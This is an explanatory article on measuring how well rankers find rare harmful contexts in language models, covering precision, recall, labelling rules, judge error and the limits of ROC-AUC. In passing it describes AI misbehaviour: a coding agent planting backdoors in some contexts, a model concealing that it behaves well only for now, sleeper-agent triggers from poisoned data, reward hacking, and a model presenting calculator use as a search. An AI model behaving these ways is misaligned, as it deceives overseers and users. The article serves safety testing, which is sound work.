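# Measuring how well a ranker finds rare harmful contexts: precision-recall, hit rate in the top fraction, and evaluations needed

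## Searching a large pool for the few contexts in which a model behaves harmfully

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, can behave well in nearly every situation and harmfully in a few. To find those few before release, testers search a large *pool* of contexts. A *context* is any input or situation in which they can run the model, such as a prompt, a conversation, or a task for an agent. It counts as *harmful* if the model behaves harmfully in it under a stated test. The pool is too large for testers to fully test every context, so they use a *ranker*, a method that scores each context with less computation than a full test and orders the pool from most to least suspect. They then test contexts from the top of the ranking until their budget runs out.

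Rankers differ a lot in quality, but the usual metric, ROC-AUC, can be a poor measure of the difference. It summarizes the ordering of the whole pool in one number. When harmful contexts are rare, a ranker can score high and still find almost none of them within a small number of evaluations.

### Why the harmful contexts are hard to find

Harmful behaviour can depend on a condition that ordinary tests never include. *Conditional misalignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model whose training data mixed 80% harmless recipes without fish and 20% recipes for poisonous fish dishes. The model appeared aligned on standard questions but misbehaved in contexts related to fish or the sea. Anyone who knew about the recipes would have tested those contexts first, but testers usually have no such hint. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* lists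 public cases, including ChatGPT encouraging self-mutilation and Gemini telling a user to die. Standard evaluations often miss such behaviour, and users encounter it after release.

A harmful behaviour too rare to show up in testing can still appear once a model has many users. Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* considers a behaviour that occurs once in a million rollouts (a *rollout* is one run of the model in one context). A test of ten thousand rollouts has about a 1% chance of showing it at least once, while ten million rollouts in public use have a chance above 99.99%.

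A coding agent might write honest code in one context but plant a backdoor in a second, related one. Once someone has the second context, they can easily confirm the behavior by running the agent there and reading what it writes. Finding that context is harder, and asking the agent is unreliable because a model that behaves well now in order to behave differently later may not reveal it. An imperfect ranker can still be useful because contexts are easier to check than to find. Ranking a harmless context near the top wastes one test, but that test also corrects the error. Ranking a harmful context so low that nobody ever tests it is a more serious mistake.

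An attacker who optimises the input enough can get almost any output from almost any model, so the existence of one input that causes harmful behaviour is weak evidence about the model. A search is more useful when its pool is limited to contexts that could plausibly come up in use. A ranker can only find contexts already in the pool, but other methods generate new ones. *ContextBench* (2025) covers methods that modify a text, while keeping it fluent, until it triggers a chosen response inside the model. Generated contexts can then be added to the pool that a ranker sorts.

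Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note in *ProEval*, a paper from Google DeepMind, that a single output can take seconds and that a reliable verdict often needs human raters or an expensive model as judge. Running several models through several benchmarks can take days of computing and thousands of dollars. Teams often test a random subset instead, which may miss rare but critical failures. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) gives an example from text classification, where the class of interest often makes up 1% of the documents or less. At 1%, labelling 1,000 random documents finds about ten that belong to the class, or one for every hundred labels. In the search for harmful contexts, each label is an *evaluation*, the full test of one context, with one or more rollouts and a final judgement.

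### What the cheap score can rest on

The simplest signals for ranking prompts come from their text. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, computed 35 text features for each prompt, including length, readability, negations and counts of certain keywords. They also scored each prompt by its average similarity in meaning to the five most similar prompts that had already failed. For one of their two models, this average did nearly as well as a predictor they trained for the purpose.

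A ranker can score an input before the model responds by using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on its way to an answer. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) fits a logistic regression to these activations to estimate the probability that the input will draw a harmful response. Another approach uses a surrogate model in place of the model under test. The surrogate of Huang and colleagues predicts which inputs will cause failures from other models' results on the same inputs, or from the inputs' similarity to ones that have caused failures before.

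None of these scores is guaranteed to work better than random selection. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when very small models were used to choose test inputs for larger ones, the choices were little or no better than random where the small model was too weak to give an informative signal.

A score can also rank harmless prompts highly because they are related to the trigger. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* describes a score for models with a hidden trigger. The method trains a clean reference model to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then scores new groups of prompts by how far the two models still differ. One suspect model misbehaved only when the user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter never triggered the behavior, but they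 scored about six standard deviations above the benign average. Such prompts give an investigator a valuable clue, but testing them is wasted effort if the goal is to count harmful contexts.

### Finding, estimating and raising alarms

Finding the members of a rare class is a different task from estimating how common they are, and *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) defines a separate objective for each. In active search, the reward is the number of members found, $u = \sum_i y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 if the $i$-th tested item belongs to the class and 0 if not. In active surveying, the goal is to minimize the variance of the estimated class size. With one test left, the searcher picks the item most likely to be a member, and the surveyor picks the item whose result would narrow the estimate most. An item that is almost certainly a member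 is therefore an excellent last pick for the searcher but nearly useless to the surveyor, because its result can already be predicted with near certainty.

Sampling a few responses per prompt can accurately estimate a model's overall rate of unsafe responses and still miss many of the prompts that produce them. Broadwater and Broadwater ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark organised by risk categories from regulation and company policies, through the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B. The share of unsafe responses was 7.50% with five responses per prompt and 7.54% in a separate run with 150. But only 771 prompts failed in the five-response run, against 1,554 in the longer one, so the shorter run missed about half of the failing prompts.

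Much recent work on rare failures estimates how often they occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying recent conversations with a candidate model to forecast how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur after release. The method needs a representative sample, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Forecasts for more common behaviour can also be wrong. In "calculator hacking", for example, the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the technical paper on the method by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for this behaviour and an actual rate of 35.2.

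Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate how often a model fails on a single prompt when its answers vary from run to run. In their main example, 2,000 rollouts typically show no failures, which gives only an upper limit on the failure rate (roughly 0.15%, at 95% confidence). This is rarity within a context, whereas a search through a pool deals mainly with rarity across contexts. The overall failure rate doesn't distinguish the two. One failure per thousand responses could mean that one context in a thousand fails every time, and a ranker could help find it. It could also mean that every context fails once in a thousand runs, in which case ranking cannot help because all contexts have the same failure rate.

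Testers also cannot use the top-ranked contexts as a sample to estimate the population's failure rate, because those contexts were chosen for looking bad. Broadwater and Broadwater warn against treating the failure rate among selected prompts as the rate for the population.

A monitor on live traffic has to judge each conversation as it comes, without seeing the rest of the pool, and its false alarms affect users. For example, a monitor that reacts to the names of pathogens will block biologists with ordinary questions. Speed also matters. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) favours activations as an early warning because a monitor can read them while the model is still generating, whereas a judge model has to wait for the finished response. A search before release doesn't interrupt users or need to keep up with generation. If 20 of the top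 100 contexts turn out to be harmful, the ranker would make a poor live monitor, with four false alarms for every true one, but this would be a very good result for a search through a pool where one context in a hundred is harmful.

The measures in the following sections serve the first job, finding harmful contexts. Searching records of what agents have already done involves the same job. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) orders agents' logged actions for human review. In one case, 79 of 4,006 actions involved the command behind a known exploit. The paper evaluates its tool by how many actions a reviewer must read before the first confirmed issue, rather than by precision and recall.

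A search that uses test results to choose what to test next can find more than a ranking fixed in advance. Garnett and colleagues illustrate this with three items and two tests. Two of the items always share a label and have, say, a 10% chance of both being members of the target class. The third is independent, with a 12% chance. A tester who always takes the most likely item starts with the third and finds 0.22 members on average. A tester who starts with one of the linked pair, then tests its twin if the first test succeeds or the third item if it fails, finds 0.31 on average. Still, a fixed order is simple to run and can be compared across rankers, and the measures below take the order as given.

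### The counts at a cut-off

Suppose the pool contains $N$ contexts, of which $R$ are harmful. The *base rate* is the share of contexts that are harmful, $R/N$. The *cut-off* is the rank at which testing stops, so a budget of 100 evaluations puts the cut-off at rank 100. Each context is either harmful or harmless, and ranks either within the cut-off or below it, which gives four counts.

Broadwater and Broadwater's study supplies a real set. After the five-response run on Qwen, 4,923 prompts had shown no failure. Giving each of them 150 more responses takes 738,450 responses, and the point of a ranker is to avoid most of that bill. The researchers did pay it, in order to check the ranking, and this is how the prompts fell with the cut-off at the top tenth:

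| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off | 201 | 292 | 493 |
| Below the cut-off | 589 | 3,841 | 4,430 |
| Whole pool | 790 | 4,133 | 4,923 |

("Harmless" here means that an automated judge saw no failure in 150 responses, which is a weaker thing than harmless.)

The base rate is 790/4,923, or 16.0%. Three further rates describe the cut-off:

- The *true-positive rate*, also called recall, is the share of all harmful contexts that lie above the cut-off: 201/790, or 25.4%.
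- The *false-positive rate* is the share of all harmless contexts that lie above it: 292/4,133, or 7.1%.
- *Precision* is the share of the contexts above the cut-off that are harmful: 201/493, or 40.8%.

The false-positive rate and precision both depend on the same 292 harmless contexts. The error looks small because these are only 7% of the 4,133 harmless contexts, but they make up 59% of the 493 contexts that the testers evaluated.

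The gap between the two rates widens as harm gets rarer. Broadwater and Broadwater repeated the exercise with a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, where 214 of 5,610 prompts were harmful, a base rate of 3.8%. Of the 561 prompts in the top tenth, 40 were harmful. The false-positive rate was 9.7%, close to Qwen's, and precision was 7.1%.

All of these figures are for a single cut-off. As the cut-off moves down the ranking, the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate rise or stay level, and both reach 100% at the bottom. Precision can rise or fall along the way, and at the bottom it equals the base rate because the testers have evaluated every context.

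### One pool, three rankings

Suppose a pool of 10,000 contexts, 100 of them harmful, so that the base rate is 1%. Three rankers order this same pool, and the 100 harmful contexts land at these ranks:

| Ranking | Ranks of the 100 harmful contexts |
|---|---|
| A | 1 to 30, then every 142nd rank: 172, 314, 456 and so on to 9,970 |
| B | every 70th rank: 70, 140, 210 and so on to 7,000 |
| C | 501 to 600 |

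The patterns are tidier than a real ranker would produce, but each has a plausible cause. Ranking A could come from a score that detects one kind of failure perfectly and misses all others, as a score based on similarity to known failures might. Ranking B suggests a weak signal, since the harmful contexts are absent from the last 3,000 ranks but spread evenly over the others. In ranking C, the harmful contexts form one unbroken block below 500 harmless ones. Those 500 could be near-misses, like the prompts that mention Harry Potter without the obsession.

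A tester with a budget of 100 evaluations sees only the contexts ranked 1 to 100. Which of the three rankings would you want with that budget, and which would you want with a budget of 1,000?

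## Building and labelling the test pool

With 100 evaluations, ranking A finds 30 harmful contexts, ranking B finds one and ranking C finds none. With 1,000, C finds all 100, A finds 36 and B finds 14. We can count these because we already know which contexts in the example are harmful. In a real pool, testers have to find out by running the model and judging what it does, and their choices can change the base rate severalfold before they score any ranker.

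### When a context counts as harmful

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a context can produce harm in one rollout and not in the next. Let $p$ be the probability that a single rollout in a given context is harmful. If rollouts are independent, all $n$ of them are harmless with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of seeing harm at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.02$, the chance of seeing harm at least once is about 10% with five rollouts and 95% with 150. Testers would therefore usually label the same context harmless after five rollouts and harmful after 150. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of seeing harm takes about $3/p$ rollouts.

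A pool mixes contexts with many values of $p$, so its base rate rises with $n$. Suppose that in the pool of 10,000, 80 contexts fail half the time, 200 fail one time in fifty and 700 fail one time in a thousand. On average, these numbers of contexts show harm at least once:

| Harm probability per rollout | Contexts | 1 rollout | 5 rollouts | 150 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 78 | 80 |
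| 0.02 | 200 | 4 | 19 | 190 |
| 0.001 | 700 | 1 | 3 | 98 |
| 0 | 9,020 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 45 | 100 | 368 |

For the same model and pool, the base rate is 0.45%, 1.0% or 3.7%, depending on the number of rollouts per context. The number of rollouts also changes which kinds of context are labelled positive. With five rollouts, most positives are contexts that fail half the time, so a ranker that only recognises blatant failures will score well. With 150, more than half are contexts that fail one time in fifty. Five rollouts label these weaker contexts mostly by chance. A second run would again mark about 19 of the 200 as positive, but only about two of those would have been marked in the first run.

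Real models show the same effect. The number of failing prompts roughly doubled in Broadwater and Broadwater's longer run. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) went much further, drawing 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The open model Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, so two models that look equally safe on single answers can differ under repeated sampling.

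Testers can avoid this dependence by setting a threshold on $p$ itself, for example by counting a context as harmful if $p$ is at least 1%. The label then means the same thing however many rollouts they run, but it is harder to apply because they have to estimate $p$. Suppose they run 150 rollouts and label a context harmful if at least two are harmful. A context with $p = 0.02$ is labelled harmful 80% of the time, but so is a context with $p = 0.005$ 17% of the time. If they required only one harmful rollout, the second figure would rise to 53%. The threshold also excludes contexts that produce harm once in a thousand rollouts, and some of those may come up constantly in use.

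If the search will run five rollouts per context, then "any harm in five rollouts" is probably the better label for scoring a ranker, since it matches what the search would find. A threshold makes more sense for identifying contexts that are dangerous in wide use. A base rate means little without the labelling rule and the number of rollouts.

### Estimating small probabilities with fewer rollouts

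Labelling a context against a threshold of one in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of direct rollouts. Several methods reduce this number by sampling from a less safe version of the model, in which the harm is common, and using those samples to estimate the original model's rate.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw $k$ responses $x_i$ to a context $c$ from the less safe model $q$, and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it compared with $q$:

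$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. If 200 of 1,000 responses are harmful and the original model is a thousand times less likely to write each of them, the estimate is 0.0002. To build $q$, the researchers add a vector to the model's internal activations that pushes it away from refusing. They then pull it back towards the original by mixing the two models' word probabilities, or by letting the original take over after the first few words. If $q$ strays too far from the original, a few responses carry nearly all the weight and the estimate becomes unstable.

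On the StrongREJECT requests and five open models, estimates from 1,000 samples generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000. The paper reports needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, including in tests of flattery and made-up facts, which used 20 questions per trait and two models. Direct counts are a weak check on small probabilities. At $p = 0.0001$, 10,000 samples contain one harmful response on average, and the comparison leaves out requests for which they contained none. The paper also reports estimates as small as $5 \times 10^{-12}$, which are too small to check by counting. The method needs access to the model's weights, and the paper tests it only on single-turn requests to models that don't reason at length before answering.

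Pernice and Aranguri's method, *logit path extrapolation*, uses models that lie between the original and the less safe version. A logit is the raw score that a model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one). At every step they mix the two models' logits,

$$\ell_\alpha = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{less safe}},$$

and sample the next token from the mixture. They found that the logarithm of the harm rate falls roughly in a straight line as $\alpha$ rises, once the rate is below 50%. They fit the line where harm is frequent enough to count and extend it to $\alpha = 1$, the original model. If the rate is 10% at $\alpha = 0.6$ and 1% at $\alpha = 0.7$, it drops tenfold with each step of 0.1 and should reach 0.001% at $\alpha = 1$.

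They tested this method on Qwen 3 4B, a copy of it that cannot refuse, and harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench. They kept the requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100, and tried to separate those it would answer at least once in 100,000 rollouts from those it would not. The method matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts. This test measures how well the method orders requests more than how accurate each estimate is. The method also beat a version of importance sampling that sampled directly from the copy that cannot refuse, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues do.

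Reichherzer and colleagues compared the two approaches on versions of Qwen3-8B trained to write secure code. Their form of extrapolation estimates both the rate and the slope of the line from one batch of 1,024 labelled rollouts, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. Tuned importance sampling was typically a little closer for short expressions that can go wrong in only one way. For whole functions, it sometimes failed badly because the less safe model made different mistakes from the original. In one case, its estimate was less than 2% of the direct count, while extrapolation was 31% too high. In another, extrapolation was five times too high and importance sampling was close. Testers cannot know beforehand which method will be more accurate, but they can compute both estimates from the same batch and treat a large gap as a warning.

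Other rare-event methods are less directly applicable here. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly edit a response to push it towards an unusual property, but tested this on a tiny model that writes children's stories.

Even with these methods, labelling a whole pool of 10,000 contexts at 500 rollouts each would take five million rollouts. The methods are more useful for a few hundred contexts whose labels are in doubt.

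### What judge errors do to a rare class

Someone also has to decide whether each rollout was harmful, and when harm is rare, even an accurate judge can produce more false positives than true ones. In the pool of 10,000, a judge that recognises 90% of harmful contexts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag 90 of the 100 harmful contexts and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. More than half of its 189 positives would be wrong, and the apparent base rate would be 1.9% instead of 1%.

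False positives scattered at random make good rankers look worse. A perfect ranker would put the 100 harmful contexts first, but its top 100 would contain only 90 of the 189 labelled positives, so its measured recall would be 48%. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) finds a similar distortion for medical classifiers at a base rate of 10%. With a labeller that recognised 90% of positives and 95% of negatives, the measured recall could be off by as much as 0.37. Reducing the labeller's false positives helped much more than increasing its recall.

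The 1% error rate in the example is per context. If the judge instead errs on 1% of harmless rollouts and testers run five per context, it wrongly flags about 485 harmless contexts rather than 99. With 10,000 rollouts per context, an error rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly flag 63% of contexts that never produce harm. Angell and colleagues' figure of 74% relies on an automated judge, so such errors could have inflated it. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so it can have erred on at most about two in 100,000 of that model's harmless responses. Unless its error rate was much higher on Llama's responses, judge error explains only part of the 74%.

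When testers know the judge's error rates, they can correct the base rate. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest does this when it estimates what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. If $r$ is the judge's recall, $f$ its false-positive rate and $\theta$ the true base rate, the measured rate is $r\theta + f(1-\theta)$. Solving for $\theta$ gives

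$$\theta = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{r - f}.$$

In the example, $(0.0189 - 0.01)/(0.90 - 0.01) = 0.01$, which is the true base rate. The result is very sensitive to $f$. Testers who believed $f$ was 0.5% would get a base rate of 1.6%, and those who believed it was 1.5% would get 0.4%. Measuring $f$ to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 harmless contexts with verdicts from a reliable human. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate. *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within their permitted scope, uses the correction only as a check beside its uncorrected figures, which seems prudent when the audit used to estimate $r$ and $f$ is small.

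The correction fails when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that evaluated customer-transaction agents and recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. It reported no failures in one set of conversations, but a zero from such a judge puts no upper limit on the true failure rate.

Correcting the base rate doesn't fix the individual labels, and a ranker's score depends on those labels. The fix that takes the least work is to judge the positives again. A person can read the 189 positives and remove the 99 false ones. A second automated judge with the same error rates would leave 81 true positives and about one false one if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. They usually aren't independent when both judges are the same model with the same instructions.

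The ten harmful contexts that the judge missed are harder to recover, because they are among the 9,811 it labelled harmless. A random audit of 1,000 of these would find about one. Even if it found none, nearly 30 could remain in the rest. The audit can put an upper bound on the number of harmful contexts the judge missed, but it can't find most of them.

Error rates also have to be measured on the right contexts. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their automated judge with a human on 200 responses and found 80% agreement. Their percentages imply that the judge wrongly flagged 17 of the 104 responses the human considered safe, a false-positive rate of 16%. The rate can't be that high across the full run, because the judge flagged only 0.63% of all responses from one of the two models. The 200 responses must have contained far more failures and difficult cases than usual. That is a sensible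 way to test a judge, but it gives the wrong $f$ for correcting results from the full run.

### When the ranker and the judge make the same mistakes

Judge errors can also make a bad ranker look good. Suppose both the judge and the ranker react to alarming vocabulary, and the ranker puts the judge's 99 false positives at the top. Its measured precision in the first 100 is about 99%, although at most one of those contexts is harmful. The perfect ranker scores only 90% on the same labels.

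Search-engine researchers have studied this problem because they use language models both to rank documents and to judge their relevance. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) found that such judges were more lenient than humans and favoured rankers that were themselves language models. They also cite a system that was built to exploit a publicly known automatic judge and came 5th under that judge but 28th under human assessment. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) turned rankers into judges and found that each judge gave its highest rating to the ranker it was made from, followed by others from the same model family.

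A search for harmful contexts has some protection against errors shared by the judge and the ranker, because the judge has access to what the model did while the ranker may have only the prompt. This protection disappears if the judge's labels depend mostly on the prompt. Using different model families for the judge and the ranker helps. It also helps to have a person read a random sample of the top-ranked positives without seeing the scores, since shared errors will be concentrated there.

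### Which contexts go into the pool

A natural pool is a random sample of the contexts the model will receive in use. It has a realistic base rate but, unless it is very large, too few positives to tell most rankers apart. Testers therefore often enrich the pool, for example by keeping all 100 harmful contexts and a random 900 of the 9,900 harmless ones, which raises the base rate from 1% to 10%. The true-positive and false-positive rates at a given score stay the same on average, but precision changes. A cut-off that catches 50 harmful contexts and 1% of the harmless ones has a precision of 34% in the natural pool and 85% in the enriched one, so testers have to adjust the enriched figure for the natural base rate to estimate precision in the natural pool.

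No conversion helps if the added harmful contexts are of a different kind. Suppose the positives come from testers trying to provoke the model and the negatives from ordinary chat logs. A ranker can then score well by telling the two sources apart, without learning anything about harm. To prevent this, each source should supply both harmful and harmless contexts. Failed attempts by the people who wrote the positives are often the best negatives. These are *hard negatives*, harmless contexts that closely resemble harmful ones. A pool without them will overstate the precision of most rankers.

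Near-duplicates cause a different error. If the 100 harmful contexts are ten faults in ten wordings each, a ranker that ranks one wording of a fault highly will probably rank the other nine highly too. The score then rests on ten independent cases, and luck affects it much more than it would with 100. Testers can keep one context from each group of duplicates or count groups instead of contexts.

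They shouldn't copy a label from one wording to another, though. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to jailbreak the model under test. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated harm probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewrite.

Relatives also matter when a ranker learns from labelled examples. A random split puts some wordings of a fault in the training data and others in the test data, so the ranker only has to recognise what it has already seen. A *grouped split* keeps all relatives on the same side. Broadwater and Broadwater divided their prompts into five parts by intent and scored each part with a predictor trained on the other four, so no prompt had a relative in the training data. Testers can also group by source, author,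 template or type of task. The right grouping depends on how new the harmful contexts will be when the ranker is in use. If testers expect unseen kinds of harm, grouping by wording is too lenient, and they should hold out whole kinds.

### When testers label only part of the pool

Labelling only the contexts that the ranker puts near the top gives the correct precision there but makes recall impossible to measure. Testers may be tempted to do this if labelling all 10,000 contexts would cost too much. Ranking A, for example, has 36 harmful contexts in its first 1,000 places and 64 below. Testers who label only the first 1,000 would find only those 36, all of them above the cut-off, and would calculate a recall of 100% when the true figure is 36%.

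Medical researchers call this *partial verification bias*, because doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients whose first test was positive. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, address it for programs that search health records for a rare outcome. They check every patient the program flags and a simple random sample of the rest. If they check $m$ of the $N_-$ unflagged patients, each of those $m$ counts $N_-/m$ times, to represent the unchecked patients as well.

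For ranking A, testers would label the first 1,000 contexts and a random 900 of the 9,000 below, so each of the 900 counts as ten. Suppose six of the 900 are harmful. That gives an estimated 60 harmful contexts below the cut-off and an estimated recall of $36/(36+60)$, or 37.5%. Tang and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 56%. The interval is wide because it rests on only six harmful contexts, but it rules out a recall close to 100%, and testers would need 1,900 labels instead of 10,000.

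Testers can sample suspicious contexts more often than others, as long as they know each context's probability of selection $\pi_i$ and weight each sampled context by $1/\pi_i$. Pinterest selects content partly by the risk scores of its safety models, and this put 6 to 11 times as many violations into the sample as selecting by number of views alone. Favoring high scores too strongly can make the estimate less precise, because a harmful item with a low score is then rarely sampled but gets a very large weight when it is. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, selecting in proportion to the risk score made the confidence interval 46% narrower than ignoring the score. Selecting in proportion to the fourth power of the score made the interval almost three times as wide as selecting in proportion to the score itself.

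The weights only work if every context had some chance of selection and the testers recorded that chance. If they picked contexts by hand because something looked odd, $\pi_i$ is unknown. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) covers methods that estimate the missing probabilities from recorded information such as the score. The standard methods assume that, given this information, selection did not depend on whether the case was truly positive. Selection based on an experienced tester's hunches would violate that assumption. Hand-picked contexts can still go on the list of discovered failures, but they should stay out of the sample used to estimate recall.

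## What ROC-AUC measures and why it misleads when harm is rare

With a labelled pool, testers can draw a ranker's *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic). They start at the bottom left corner of a square and go down the ranking one context at a time. Each harmful context moves the curve up by $1/R$, and each harmless one moves it right by $1/(N-R)$. The curve's height is the true-positive rate so far, and its horizontal position is the false-positive rate. A perfect ranker's curve goes straight up and then straight across, while a random ranking stays close to the diagonal. *ROC-AUC* is the area under the curve, which is 1 for the perfect ranker and about 0.5 for the random one.

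The area is also the probability that a random harmful context outranks a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. Each harmless context adds a column of width $1/(N-R)$ under the curve, and the column's height is the share of harmful contexts ranked above that harmless one. The columns therefore add up to the fraction of the $R(N-R)$ harmful-harmless pairs in which the harmful context ranks higher. For example, if five contexts are ranked harmful, harmless, harmless, harmful, harmless, the first harmful context outranks three harmless ones and the second outranks one, so the ROC-AUC is 4/6, or 0.67.

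For a long ranking, it is easier to work from the ranks. If the harmful contexts are at ranks $r_1 < r_2 < \dots < r_R$, then the $i$-th of them has $r_i - i$ harmless contexts above it, and

$$\text{ROC-AUC} = 1 - \frac{1}{R(N-R)}\sum_{i=1}^{R}(r_i - i).$$

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that ROC-AUC also equals one minus the average false-positive rate with the threshold set at each positive's score. In the pool of 10,000, a ranker with a ROC-AUC of 0.95 therefore places, on average, 5% of the 9,900 harmless contexts above each harmful one. That is about 500 contexts, five times a budget of 100.

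### Why the base rate drops out

The true-positive rate depends only on the harmful contexts, and the false-positive rate only on the harmless ones. Randomly enriching a pool with harmful contexts therefore leaves the ROC curve and its area the same on average. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) checked this by simulation in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They generated scores for three classifiers of different quality on datasets of 10,000 items, of which 50%, 10% or 1% were positive, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. Each classifier's median ROC-AUC was the same at all three base rates.

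Precision does change with the base rate. Let $\pi = R/N$ be the base rate, and let TPR and FPR stand for the true- and false-positive rates. The pool has $\pi N$ harmful contexts, of which $\pi N \cdot \text{TPR}$ lie above the cut-off. They share that space with $(1-\pi)N \cdot \text{FPR}$ harmless ones, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

Suppose a cut-off catches 80% of the harmful contexts and lets through 5% of the harmless ones. For a pool of 10,000, the formula gives:

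| Base rate | Harmful above the cut-off | Harmless above the cut-off | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

All three rows are the same point on the same ROC curve. Base rates in computer security are often even lower. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (Haluška, Brabec and Komárek, 2023) puts them at one in 100,000 and below. At one in 100,000, the same point means 6,250 false positives for every true positive.

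The formula also shows how low the false-positive rate must be. Half the contexts above the cut-off are harmful when the true-positive rate is $(1-\pi)/\pi$ times the false-positive rate, which is 99 times at a base rate of 1%. To reach that level, a ranker that catches 80% of harmful contexts could place no more than 0.8% of the harmless ones above the cut-off.

### Scoring the three rankings

The rank formula gives these scores for the worked example:

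| Ranking | ROC-AUC | Harmful in the first 100 | Harmful in the first 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.646 | 30 | 36 |
| B | 0.648 | 1 | 14 |
| C | 0.949 | 0 | 100 |

B scores slightly higher than A, although A finds thirty times as many harmful contexts in the first 100. C has by far the highest score and finds none.

Both rankings do have a ROC-AUC of 0.65. Ranking A puts 30 harmful contexts at the very top, where they outrank every harmless one, and spaces the other 70 evenly through the rest, where they outrank about half of the harmless ones. Its score is therefore $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$. Ranking B spaces the harmful contexts evenly over the first 70% of the pool, so on average about 35% of the harmless contexts rank above them, and the score is again 0.65. But ROC-AUC averages over the whole ranking, while a tester with 100 evaluations sees only the first 1%. Those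 100 contexts can cover at most the leftmost 1% of the ROC curve's width.

McDermott and colleagues prove that swapping a harmful context with the harmless one directly above it raises ROC-AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking. In this pool, moving a harmful context up past 1,000 harmless ones raises ROC-AUC by 0.001, whether it moves from rank 1,001 to first place or from rank 9,000 to rank 8,000, which the tester will never notice. Moving C's whole block of harmful contexts to the top would increase the number found in 100 evaluations from zero to 100, but would raise ROC-AUC only from 0.95 to 1.

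A ranking of this pool with an ROC-AUC of 0.99 must have at least one harmful context in the first 100, but a ranking with 0.98 might have none. If the first 100 contexts are all harmless, every harmful context has at least 100 of the 9,900 harmless ones above it, so the ROC-AUC can't exceed $1 - 100/9{,}900$, or about 0.9899.

The same mismatch occurs in real data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) studied attacks that guess whether an example was in a model's training data. One simple attack guesses "yes" when the model's error on the example is low. It was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. Yet among the 1% of examples with the lowest error, where the attack was most confident, only 48% were members. The attack beat chance almost entirely by recognising non-members with high error. An attack that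 identified one member in a thousand with certainty and guessed at random on the rest would threaten privacy much more, but its ROC-AUC would be lower, barely above 0.5.

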